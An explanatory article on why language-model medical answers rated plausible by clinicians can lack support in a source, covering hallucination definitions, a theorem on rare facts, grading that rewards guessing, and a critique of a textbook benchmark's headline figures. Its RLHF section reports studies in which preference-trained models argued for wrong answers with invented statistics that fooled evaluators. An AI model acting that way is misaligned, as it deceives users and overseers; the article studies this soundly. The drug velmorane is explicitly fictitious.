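# Why plausible medical answers from language models can be unsupported: clinician ratings and evidence-checked accuracy

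## What it means for a medical answer to be plausible, supported and correct

Medical question answering means answering questions about health, disease or treatment. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer in free text. A patient might describe a rash or a doctor might ask about a dose, and the model writes anything from a sentence to a page. Often the model is also given a text to work from, called the supplied source, such as a textbook passage, a clinical guideline or the patient's record.

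A program can mark a multiple-choice exam against its key, but a free-text answer has no key, so a person or another model must judge it. Even where a key exists, it covers little of what the model wrote. A system can pick the right option but give reasons that the source does not support, as Jang, Joshi and Yu note in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026). A judge can assess whether an answer seems reasonable, whether the supplied source supports it, or whether it is correct, and each assessment needs its own procedure.

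A plausibility rating measures how reasonable an answer seems to a rater who reads it without checking each claim against a source. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a typical study of this kind, five licensed physicians read 30 posts from r/AskDocs, an online forum for medical questions, along with answers from three models. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on medical accuracy, completeness and several other qualities. A "medical accuracy" score collected this way records the physician's belief after reading the answer. That belief may well be right, but the score isn't tied to any particular source text.

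A relevance rating is an even weaker guide to truth, since it measures how useful a question and answer are for a field such as general practice. Relevance and truth are easy to confuse. *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) uses "plausibility" for the share of items that scored 5 out of 5 for relevance.

A claim, or atomic fact, is the smallest statement in an answer that a reader can check by itself. It is supported if it is stated in the supplied source or follows from it, and unsupported otherwise, whether true or false. A claim that conflicts with the source is both contradicted and unsupported, but many unsupported claims don't conflict with the source. Whether a claim is correct depends on the best current medical evidence, regardless of what the supplied source contains.

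*ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had experts from 32 fields write questions from their own work and score the models' replies separately for usefulness, support and correctness. The experts marked 87–89% of the answers from GPT-4, working without a search engine, as useful, yet the web pages it cited did not match its claims more than 60% of the time. Across all the systems, about 35% of medical claims lacked complete support, while in many fields experts rated over 85% of claims correct. The models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it separates the three scores.

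### An invented example

In this invented example, a doctor asks a language model how to start velmorane, a fictitious tablet for high blood pressure, in a 62-year-old patient. The model receives this passage: "Velmorane is a once-daily tablet for adults with high blood pressure. The usual starting dose is 10 mg. Patients with severe kidney disease should start at 5 mg. Measure blood pressure again after four weeks."

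The model writes: "Start velmorane at 10 mg once a day. Lowering high blood pressure reduces the risk of stroke. Grapefruit juice raises the level of velmorane in the blood. The starting dose is the same in severe kidney disease."

Suppose that trials outside the passage found no effect of grapefruit juice on velmorane, and that the passage is right about the kidneys.

| Claim | Checked against the passage | Correct? |
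|---|---|---|
| Start at 10 mg once a day | Supported | Yes |
| Lowering high blood pressure reduces stroke risk | Unsupported (absent) | Yes |
| Grapefruit juice raises the drug's level | Unsupported (absent) | No |
| Same starting dose in severe kidney disease | Contradicted | No |

A physician who sees only the question and the answer could reasonably give the answer a top rating. Ten milligrams is an ordinary dose, and the link between blood pressure and stroke is well known. Grapefruit juice raises blood levels of some real blood pressure drugs, such as felodipine, so the warning seems careful. Many drugs need no dose change in kidney disease. General medical knowledge makes the false claims harder to spot, because each one is true of some other drug.

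A reader who has the passage can reject the kidney claim in seconds. The grapefruit claim is harder to check because it doesn't appear in the passage, so showing that it is false takes another source. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) give a general reason why readers miss such errors. The errors use the right clinical terms and appear to follow a coherent logic, so a reader without expertise has little reason to doubt them.

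A claim can also be supported but incorrect, as the first claim would be if a later trial showed that 10 mg was too high. Whether a claim is supported also depends on which text counts as the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models to answer questions from four heart and diabetes guidelines and to attach verbatim quotes to their claims. The quotes from Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, fully supported 37.1% of its claims. When the researchers searched the guideline sections that the model had read for better quotes, the share of those same claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1%.

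It can also be unclear whether a claim follows from its source. Kim and colleagues' examples of medical hallucination include a summary in which a patient denied leg swelling, while in the original note she denied edema. They class the leg swelling as a hallucinated symptom because edema can affect any part of the body. But a patient who denies swelling anywhere has surely denied it in the legs, so another annotator could reasonably mark the claim as supported.

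### Intrinsic errors, extrinsic errors and "hallucination"

An older vocabulary for these faults comes from research on summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They called a fault intrinsic if the summary misrepresented material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material that a reader could not infer from the article. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines the terms slightly more sharply. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output cannot be verified from it. Suppose an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary in which the regulator rejected the vaccine has an intrinsic fault. A sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article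 never mentions, is extrinsic. Pham and Vo (2024), in *Towards Reliable Medical Question Answering*, apply both terms to medical answers.

In the velmorane answer, the kidney claim is intrinsic. The stroke and grapefruit claims are both extrinsic, but one is true and the other false, so "extrinsic" does not mean "wrong". Maynez and colleagues met the same problem when their annotators found hallucinated material, mostly additions from outside the article, in 76.9% of the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists. But over 90% of the extrinsic additions made by the 2020 summarization models were erroneous. Whether a true addition should count as an error is still disputed. In medicine, *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict source-checking ignores legitimate clinical inference.

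The word "hallucination" covers all of this and more. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles from five leading conferences, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also argue that surface plausibility is no longer a useful part of the definition, because current models are fluent by default and nearly all their outputs sound plausible.

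Medical studies also define hallucination in different ways. For the test set in *MedHalu* (2024), researchers prompted a model to write plausible but incorrect answers, so hallucination there means false content. Kim and colleagues include any misleading medical content. Colelough and colleagues say the field has no broadly accepted definition and adopt a very wide one that covers false content, irrelevant content and content that departs from the instructions. The velmorane answer contains two hallucinations if the term means false content, but three under the definition of Maynez and colleagues.

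A paper's published rate sometimes differs from its own definition. Jang and colleagues distinguish factuality, or agreement with established medical knowledge, from faithfulness, or agreement with what the model was given. For questions about patient records, a judge model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not in context. Their definition of "contextual inconsistency" covers claims that the source contradicts or omits, but the rate they report counts only contradictions. For the velmorane answer, the reported rate would be one claim in four, while a rate based on the definition would be three in four.

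*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) states the two main criteria formally. For a reference text R and a claim c in the answer, R ⊨ c means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts the claim.

- Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if R ⊭ c for at least one claim.
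- Under the factual-correctness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if, for at least one claim, R ⊨ ¬c or c is a specific factual statement that is untrue.

The whole velmorane answer fails both tests. Cut it down to its first two sentences and it fails only the faithfulness test.

To test how much the definition of hallucination matters, Valjakka and colleagues had a human annotator label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness. A second annotator labelled a third of them, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81. Seven models then judged the same answers. With a faithfulness-style prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 381 answers that the human had passed. With a prompt that separated absence from contradiction, it flagged only 76, but the number of errors it missed rose from 4 to 47. This was the largest shift among the seven models; Claude Opus 4.7's wrongly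 flagged answers fell from 84 to 54. These were short reference answers on general topics, so the figures do not carry over to medicine, but a hallucination rate is hard to interpret in any field without a stated definition.

### Checking by machine

Checking every claim against a source by hand is slow, so many studies automate some of the work. Retrieval is an automatic search for passages that a model can use to answer a question or check a claim. A verifier is a model used to classify whether the retrieved text supports a claim. Macro F1 measures how well a detector identifies correct and faulty answers, giving the two groups equal weight. On a balanced test, a detector that gives every answer the same label scores only 33.3 out of 100.

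*MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely the first two depend on each other. The study used planted errors, which are mistakes that researchers put into a text to see whether readers or software find them. Most were changes to a word or a number. A strong model reached a macro F1 of 91 when given the right passage but only about 35 when given a wrong one, which was worse than with no passage. A verifier's verdict of "unsupported" may therefore mean that the claim is bad, or only that the search returned the wrong passage.

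### Two measures of the gap

Suppose a study has both plausibility ratings and support checks for a set of answers. Let p be the share of answers with the top plausibility rating, and s the share that are fully supported, meaning that the source supports every claim in them. The simplest measure of the gap between plausibility and support is p − s.

The other measure, u, is the share of top-rated answers that contain at least one unsupported claim, counting contradicted claims as unsupported. Calculating u requires clinician ratings and evidence checks of the same answers, whereas p − s can be calculated from two totals.

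Calculating u is worth the extra work because p − s doesn't show whether the top-rated answers are the supported ones. If 80 of 100 answers get the top rating and 80 are fully supported, p − s is zero. If they are the same 80 answers, u is also zero and the raters have separated the answers perfectly. But all 20 answers with unsupported claims could be among the top-rated ones, which would make u 20 out of 80, or 25%. The difference can even be negative when top-rated answers contain unsupported claims. If strict raters give only 50 top ratings, p − s is −30 points, and up to 20 of those 50 answers may still contain an unsupported claim.

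The totals alone show only that u lies between 1 − s/p (or zero, if that is negative) and (1 − s)/p (or one, if that is larger). When nearly every answer gets the top rating, the rating barely separates the answers, so the range is narrow and u must be close to 1 − s, the overall rate of unsupported answers. Whenever u equals that overall rate, a top rating carries no information about whether an answer is supported.

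Another reason to prefer u is that it estimates how likely an excellent-seeming answer is to contain something the source does not support, which is what a clinician reading the answer wants to know. However, u rises with answer length, since one unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, about 40% of ten-claim answers will contain at least one unsupported claim.

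*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) provides something close to u on real data. Medical professionals, medical trainees and AI researchers rated chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, first as a whole on a three-point accuracy scale and then section by section. Medical experts and fact-checkers then ruled mainly on the sections where raters disagreed with each other or with a model acting as judge. Among answers with at least three sections and the highest possible average rating, most had an error in at least one section, and several had errors in more than half their sections. Overall ratings tracked errors loosely, with a correlation of −0.39 between the rating and the share of faulty sections. Individual raters caught only about a fifth of the faulty sections. The experts and fact-checkers looked for factual errors without a supplied source to check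 against, and when two fact-checkers judged the same section, they disagreed a third of the time.

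## Why language models write convincing claims that no source supports

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to assign high probability to a huge body of text, mostly by predicting each word from the words before it. In post-training, developers adjust it to give useful answers, often by rewarding outputs that graders or human raters score highly. Both stages can lead to well-written claims that no source supports, for different reasons.

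### Predicting text

The velmorane passage includes the sentence "Patients with severe kidney disease should start at 5 mg." Medical texts contain a vast number of sentences like it, so a model can easily learn the pattern. The dose is harder to learn because it may appear in only a handful of documents and can't be inferred from text about other drugs. A model that hasn't learned the dose still gives high probability to sentences of this form with the wrong number, such as 2.5 or 10.

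Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They compared writing with a classification test, in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Write err for the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv for the share of test items it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

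err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the probability that the training text gives them. The inequality follows in three steps.

1. Since the test is half valid text and half errors, 2·err_iiv equals the share of valid text below the threshold plus the share of errors above it.
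2. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|. If a fraction f of all errors lies up there, the model writes one of them with probability at least f.
3. The model's own output falls below the threshold about as often as valid text does, give or take δ. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

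Adding the errors from steps 2 and 3 gives the result. For a birthday that the training text never mentions, classification is about as accurate as random guessing, so err_iiv is close to 1/2. The ratio |V|/|E| is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Ordinary pretraining also keeps δ small, because whenever δ is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its training loss. The bound is therefore close to 1.

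For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the theorem suggests that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found in a controlled setting that the hallucination rate rose with the share of facts seen once, as the theory predicts. They also lowered the rate by deliberately miscalibrating the model towards facts it had learned well.

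In the theorem, an "error" is a false statement, and the proof assumes that the training text contains none. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala counts anything in the source documents as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it writes something absent from Wikipedia. That is close to "unsupported", with the whole training corpus as the source. Neither version deals with a supplied passage. The true remark about strokes in the velmorane answer would be valid under the 2025 theorem even though the passage doesn't contain it.

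The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed database and a calculator, which answers "I don't know" to everything else, never makes an error, though it is badly calibrated as a model of text. This is compatible with a proof by Xu and colleagues, described in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, because that proof counts any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, relies on a model being able to decline to answer when it is uncertain.

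### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when its confidence is low. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning that their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining.

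Suppose a doctor asks at what level of kidney function to halve a dose, and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. Under the usual grading, a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero. Guessing therefore scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing would still score higher on average even if the chance of being right were only 3%.

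Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both answer 60 questions correctly. On the other 40, one model abstains and the other guesses, with a 30% chance of being right each time.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 | −12 |

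The last column follows the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. Each question states a confidence target t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a chance p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric might still score an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinated content. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing because a guess has some chance of earning credit and an abstention has none. It is less certain how much this incentive explains the behaviour of today's models, because the researchers did not train one model under each kind of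 grading and compare the results.

In a long medical answer, a model can partly abstain by leaving out doubtful details. Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for that either.

### Training on what raters prefer

Much post-training uses human judgement instead of an answer key. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is unlikely to learn anything the raters overlook.

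Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured which errors raters overlook. One group of crowdworkers gave 900 outputs (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers) an overall score from 1 to 5, and another group marked specific errors in the same outputs. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Raters who penalize refusals this heavily encourage a model to guess, much as benchmarks do.

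In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors. The three researchers checked a smaller sample themselves.

| Style of the output | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
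| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The more assertive outputs contained more errors, but crowdworkers reported fewer errors in them. Each of the researchers' percentages is based on only about 60 outputs, and the researchers were not neutral judges, but the gap for authoritative text is too large to be explained by noise. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though perhaps partly because better answers sound more assertive. The evidence that RLHF itself makes models more assertive is weak, because it comes from comparing Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, with another company's model that differed in many other ways.

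*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same model before and after preference training. In the main task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct.

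| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements by evaluators | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model used made-up statistics to persuade an evaluator to accept a wrong answer about academic publishing.

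These numbers need a large caveat because the reward model never saw the story, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found when they examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The model being trained saw only the first few hundred words, which was too little to answer the question in about 86–88% of cases. With little chance to learn the right answers, it could mainly learn to be persuasive. When the researchers supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

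Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, they say that people commonly cut texts short in practice, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. The critics are right that this is a poor test of RLHF in general, and the paper should have disclosed the setup. But the flaw is informative about medical answers, because physicians who rate answers without a source are in a similar position to that reward model. Training on their ratings can reward an unsupported claim whenever it sounds right to them.

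Several studies cited by Kalai and colleagues found that preference training can also reduce hallucinations, particularly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This fits the same account, since raters can penalize errors they recognize, but they may not recognize a wrong dose threshold for an unfamiliar drug.

### Why a supplied passage does not solve the problem

If a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, giving it the right passage should help, and studies of retrieval have generally found that it does. The model predicts each word from the passage, the question and the answer so far, using numerical weights set during training. The passage makes its own content more likely to appear, but it doesn't change those weights, so associations learned in training can still shape the answer. The finished sentence doesn't show which words came from the passage and which came from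 training.

The velmorane answer shows two ways this can go wrong. The passage doesn't mention grapefruit juice, so that sentence could only have come from associations with other drugs. The passage explicitly covers kidney disease, but the model followed the more common pattern of no dose change. A model could also blend sources within one sentence, such as by combining the drug and patient group from the passage with a threshold from an older guideline. The result would be a near miss, a kind of error that researchers have found in cardiology answers.

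Outdated guidance is a particular risk. Kim and colleagues list how quickly medical knowledge changes among the field's special difficulties. A superseded recommendation may appear in years of textbooks and articles, while its replacement appears in only a few recent documents. The training text then contains many examples of the old version, so the model may give it high probability and state it instead of abstaining. The theorem about rare facts doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the training text is true.

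Direct evidence for blending is limited. Kim and colleagues suggest that retrieval can help less if a model struggles to reconcile the retrieved text with its internal knowledge, but this is an interpretation of benchmark scores. To test it, researchers would have to change a passage's content, keep the model and question the same, and check which claims in the answer change to match. The guideline study by Zhang and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because the claims that still lacked full support after the search for better quotes may have come from training, misreading or reasonable inference.

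A model can misread a source even when the source contains all the evidence it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. A reasoning model from the same company, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out and got it right, so more computation can fix some errors of this kind. More computation does less to reduce the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still gives zero for "the passage does not say" when a search finds nothing useful.

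### How far the account applies to medicine

The theorem holds for any subject, but the minimum error rate it guarantees depends on the facts. In the version for arbitrary facts, the bound subtracts two divided by the smallest number of wrong alternatives for any question. For birthdays, that is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. For a dose with ten plausible wrong values, it is 20 percentage points, so even if a fifth of the doses appeared only once in the training data, the theorem would not guarantee any errors, though they could still occur.

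*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only from observations, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. Many medical facts are systematic. For example, the fact that a drug cleared by the kidneys needs a lower dose in kidney failure is largely systematic, though the exact cut-off at which a guideline lowers the dose is partly convention. I suspect models do better on the direction of a dose change than on the cut-off, but these studies don't measure this.

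The preference experiments are further from medicine. They used lay raters or students, general tasks and models that are now several generations old. Physicians should catch more medical errors than crowdworkers do, but planted-error experiments are a reason not to assume they catch many more. The problem persists in newer models. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 5,000 medical reasoning items and still lists hallucination, grounding and calibration among the open problems.

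Researchers could test this explanation directly by training two copies of one medical model on physicians' ratings, showing the source to the raters of only one copy. If this explanation is right, the copy whose raters didn't see the source should produce more top-rated answers with unsupported claims (a higher u), even if both copies earn the same average rating.

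## The textbook study behind the 98.8% and 19.7% figures

A study by Colelough and colleagues seems to have directly measured the gap between plausibility and support. They had Llama-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, write 5,543 question-answer pairs from passages in medical textbooks. They report that 98.8% of the responses received "maximal plausibility" and that 19.7% contained hallucinations (95% confidence interval 18.6 to 20.7). The obvious reading is that experts found almost all the responses plausible, including the fifth that contained hallucinations.

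That reading is mistaken because the 98.8% is a score for relevance to general practice, while the 19.7% appears to be a count of reviewers' flags. The two percentages may not describe the same items.

### How the researchers made and reviewed the items

The researchers took passages from public-domain textbooks and dropped those that were very short or contained few named terms. They gave the model each remaining passage with a template, and it wrote one question and its answer. The model was therefore writing questions from a text it had been given, rather than answering medical questions from other people. Software rejected badly formed items and had the model try again. For multiple-choice and list questions, it also made some of the wrong options harder to rule out.

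The items come in seven formats. Three are closed: true/false, multiple choice, and lists from which the reader picks every correct option. The others are short answers, "multi-hop" questions that need several steps of reasoning, and an "inverse" version of each. Examples on the website of ClinIQLink, a 2025 competition built on the same data, show that inverse items contain a deliberate mistake. In one, the question is which area of skin the second thoracic nerve serves. The item includes a false answer about the upper back and an explanation that this answer leaves out the arm and the front of the chest. In inverse multi-hop items, one step of the reasoning is wrong.

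Inverse items make up 1,625 of the 5,543 items, so the model had to write something false in 29% of cases. Reviewers of these items have to decide whether the intended mistake is actually wrong and whether the explanation is right, which is quite different from checking an ordinary answer.

Reviewers saw each pair next to its source passage and scored its relevance to general practice from 1 to 5. They could flag a pair as a "dispute" if they found a factual error, or as "feedback" if the hallucination was easier to see. About 45% of the items went to a second reviewer, who did not see the first reviewer's verdict, and two adjudicators settled conflicts. Judgements took an average of 2.05 minutes across this experiment and a second one.

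The researchers call these reviewers "clinicians" and "expert medical annotators" in the 2026 paper, and "crowd verifiers" in its ethics statement. *Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the same review website and the same number of disputes, but identifies the reviewers as paid medical students. Medical students may be able to compare a question with a textbook paragraph, but calling them clinicians makes the 98.8% plausibility figure sound more authoritative than it is.

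### A relevance score called plausibility

Colelough and colleagues report 98.8% plausibility, which is the share of items (5,476 of 5,543) that scored 5 for relevance. Each score covers the question and answer together, so an item about the starting dose of a common blood pressure drug can score 5 even if the answer gives the wrong dose. Because the passages came from medical textbooks, very high relevance scores are about what one would expect.

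A revised version of the paper, dated 7 May 2026, keeps the headline figures and explains that "plausibility" means clinical relevance, not fluency. In the discussion, the researchers still take the 98.8% as a sign of appropriate terminology, good grammar and a professional tone, although nobody rated those qualities.

The relevance figure has also changed. On 1 May 2025, 4,978 of 5,118 items (97.3%) had the top score and 140 had a lower one. By the 2026 paper, the collection had grown by 425 items, but the number with a lower score had fallen to 67. The researchers don't explain the drop.

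The bigger problem is that the same reviewers scored relevance and raised the flags, and they had the source in front of them. A reviewer who gives a pair 5 for relevance and then disputes the answer has not been misled by it. Testing whether plausible answers mislead experts would require ratings from people who judged the answers without checking them against the passages. This experiment has no such ratings, so it can't provide u, the share of top-rated answers with an unsupported claim.

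The researchers also report no significant correlation between plausibility and hallucination, without giving a coefficient. They could hardly have found one with these scores, because only 67 of the 5,543 items were rated below the top score for relevance. Assuming all the flagged items are among the 5,543, comparing those 67 with the rest gives a correlation between low relevance and hallucination of −0.05 if none of the 67 were hallucinations and 0.22 if all of them were. Any other distribution of the errors would give a value between these two.

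### What counted as a hallucination

In their introduction, Colelough and colleagues propose counting any content that the source paragraph does not support as a hallucination. Their formal definition is much wider, but the number they report seems to come from reviewers' flags instead. Reviewers left 641 feedback flags and 461 disputes, 1,102 in total, but the paper reports 1,090 hallucinations. The difference of 12 could be items that received both a feedback flag and a dispute, or items that the adjudicators cleared.

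A flag is weaker evidence than a finding that a particular claim is unsupported. The results table describes the 641 as "comment-only feedback", so some may concern wording or layout, which would make 19.7% too high. The figure would be too low if reviewers missed errors, and 3,042 of the items had only one reviewer. The confidence interval accounts for neither problem because it reflects only the number of items.

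RealMedQA, an earlier data set that Colelough and colleagues describe in their background section, shows how much the reviewers' instructions matter. A model also generated these medical question-answer pairs, but clinicians accepted only 19% of the 1,200. They rejected pairs that were implausible or whose answers did not address the question effectively, so the other 81% were not necessarily hallucinations.

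### Whether the flagged items are among the 5,543

The claim that reviewers gave hallucinated items the top score can be true only if the flagged items are among those with a recorded score, and the paper can be read either way on whether they are.

If the 1,090 flagged items are among the 5,543, at least 1,023 of them must have had the top score, because only 67 of the 5,543 scored lower: 19 scored 1, 19 scored 2, 7 scored 3 and 22 scored 4.

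If the flagged items are instead separate from the 5,543, and each has only one flag, there would be 5,543 + 641 + 461 = 6,645 items in all. Reviewers would have flagged 1,102 of them, or 16.6%, and the relevance scores of the flagged items would be unknown.

| | Flagged items among the 5,543 | Flagged items separate |
|---|---|---|
| Total items | 5,543 | 6,645 |
| Share flagged | 19.7% | 16.6% |
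| Flagged items known to have the top relevance score | At least 1,023 | None |
| Share of items with a recorded top score that are flagged | 18.7–19.9% | 0% |

The published hallucination rate fits the first reading because its denominator is 5,543. The paper's "answerability" figure of 80.2% fits it too, since the researchers get it by subtracting the flags from 5,543. They also describe the full release as a 5,543-item benchmark that includes hallucination labels.

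Other parts of the paper fit only the second reading. The results table lists the flags under the heading "extra rows". The researchers also call 5,476 pairs "uncontested" and divide that number by the 6,645 generated pairs to get the share that was ideal, 82.4%. If the flagged items were among the 5,543, at least 1,023 of the "uncontested" pairs would have been contested.

The figures in the 2025 overview are consistent with this. By May 2025 reviewers had flagged 1,062 pairs, which Colelough and colleagues held back from the competition. Of the 5,118 verified pairs, 4,978 had the top relevance score, and all of these went into the test. Only the other 140, which scored lower, could have been flagged, so at least 922 of the 1,062 flagged pairs were not among the 5,118. If none of them were, reviewers had flagged 17.2% of 6,180 pairs by that date.

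The second reading is therefore more likely, but a mixture is possible because one reviewer could have approved a pair that another flagged. The labels would settle the question, but access to their repository is restricted to academic use.

The choice of reading hardly affects the error rate, since 16.6% and 19.7% are close, but it greatly affects the contrast between the two headline figures. On the second reading, the study doesn't record any flagged item with a top relevance score or a top plausibility rating.

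### Which formats drew the flags

The flags are spread very unevenly. The last column below shows the number of flags divided by the number of items listed for each format, which is how the published rate is calculated.

| Format | Items | Feedback | Disputes | Flags per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 855 | 144 | 223 | 42.9 |
| Multiple choice | 904 | 181 | 108 | 32.0 |
| Short answer | 448 | 44 | 15 | 13.2 |
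| Short inverse | 813 | 94 | 13 | 13.2 |
| True/false | 897 | 54 | 53 | 11.9 |
| Multi-hop | 814 | 57 | 34 | 11.2 |
| Multi-hop inverse | 812 | 67 | 15 | 10.1 |
| All | 5,543 | 641 | 461 | 19.9 |

List and multiple-choice questions make up under a third of the items but received 656 of the 1,102 flags, or 60%. The four free-text formats, which are closer to what a doctor or patient would read, received 339 flags on 2,887 items, or 11.7 per 100 (10.5% if the flagged items are separate). "Almost one in five" is an average over very different tasks and is well above the rate for free text.

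The list format may explain much of this. A list question has several options, and a mistake about any of them invalidates the item. ClinIQLink's example offers six options for the four chambers of the heart, two of them invented ("top atrium" and "bottom ventricle"). Real items are harder, and when software makes the wrong options more plausible, some of them may turn out to be correct. A reviewer should reject such an item, but the fault is in the question's design and couldn't occur in an ordinary written answer. The researchers don't break the flags down by cause, so nobody outside the project can tell how many items had this fault.

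### The second experiment

The second experiment is closer to ordinary question answering. It grew out of the competition, for which 43 participants registered but only one team, Preceptor AI, submitted working systems. The organizers also tested various public models. The models answered from memory unless a team had added its own retrieval, so most answers were not based on a supplied source.

At first the organizers scored the free-text answers automatically, by their similarity to a reference answer. The score was

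S = 0.4·(word similarity) + 0.4·(sentence similarity) + 0.2·(whole-answer similarity) − 0.25

with negative values set to zero. The subtraction was there because even unrelated sentences have some similarity. Similarity is a poor stand-in for truth, however. If a reference answer gives a starting dose of 5 mg and a model writes 10 mg, nearly every word still matches. The formula also has an odd property: a perfect match scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so a further rule that rounds scores of 0.95 or more up to 1 can never apply.

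Scoring answers by their similarity to a reference limits what the competition can show about verifiers. For each question, Preceptor AI's main system retrieved up to 20 passages and drafted an answer, and a verifier then scored every claim. If any claim scored below 0.8, the system searched for more evidence and tried again, for up to four rounds. It scored lower than Llama 3.3 70B, which had no retrieval, on all four free-text formats. The checking may not have helped, or the system's answers may just have been worded less like the reference. Colelough and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of similarity does not measure whether one statement follows from another, and they found that the automatic scores did not separate the best answers from mediocre ones.

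So the researchers turned to human raters, who were again paid medical students, according to the 2025 overview. For each question, the raters ranked eight answers from best to worst and labelled each one good, okay or bad. They produced 2,685 rankings but barely agreed on the order.

The 2026 paper treats the eight as language models, but according to the overview, they were six public models, Preceptor AI's best system and the competition's own reference answers, which were the answer key for the others. The reference answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, which was also one of the six public models and had finished first on the automatic leaderboard.

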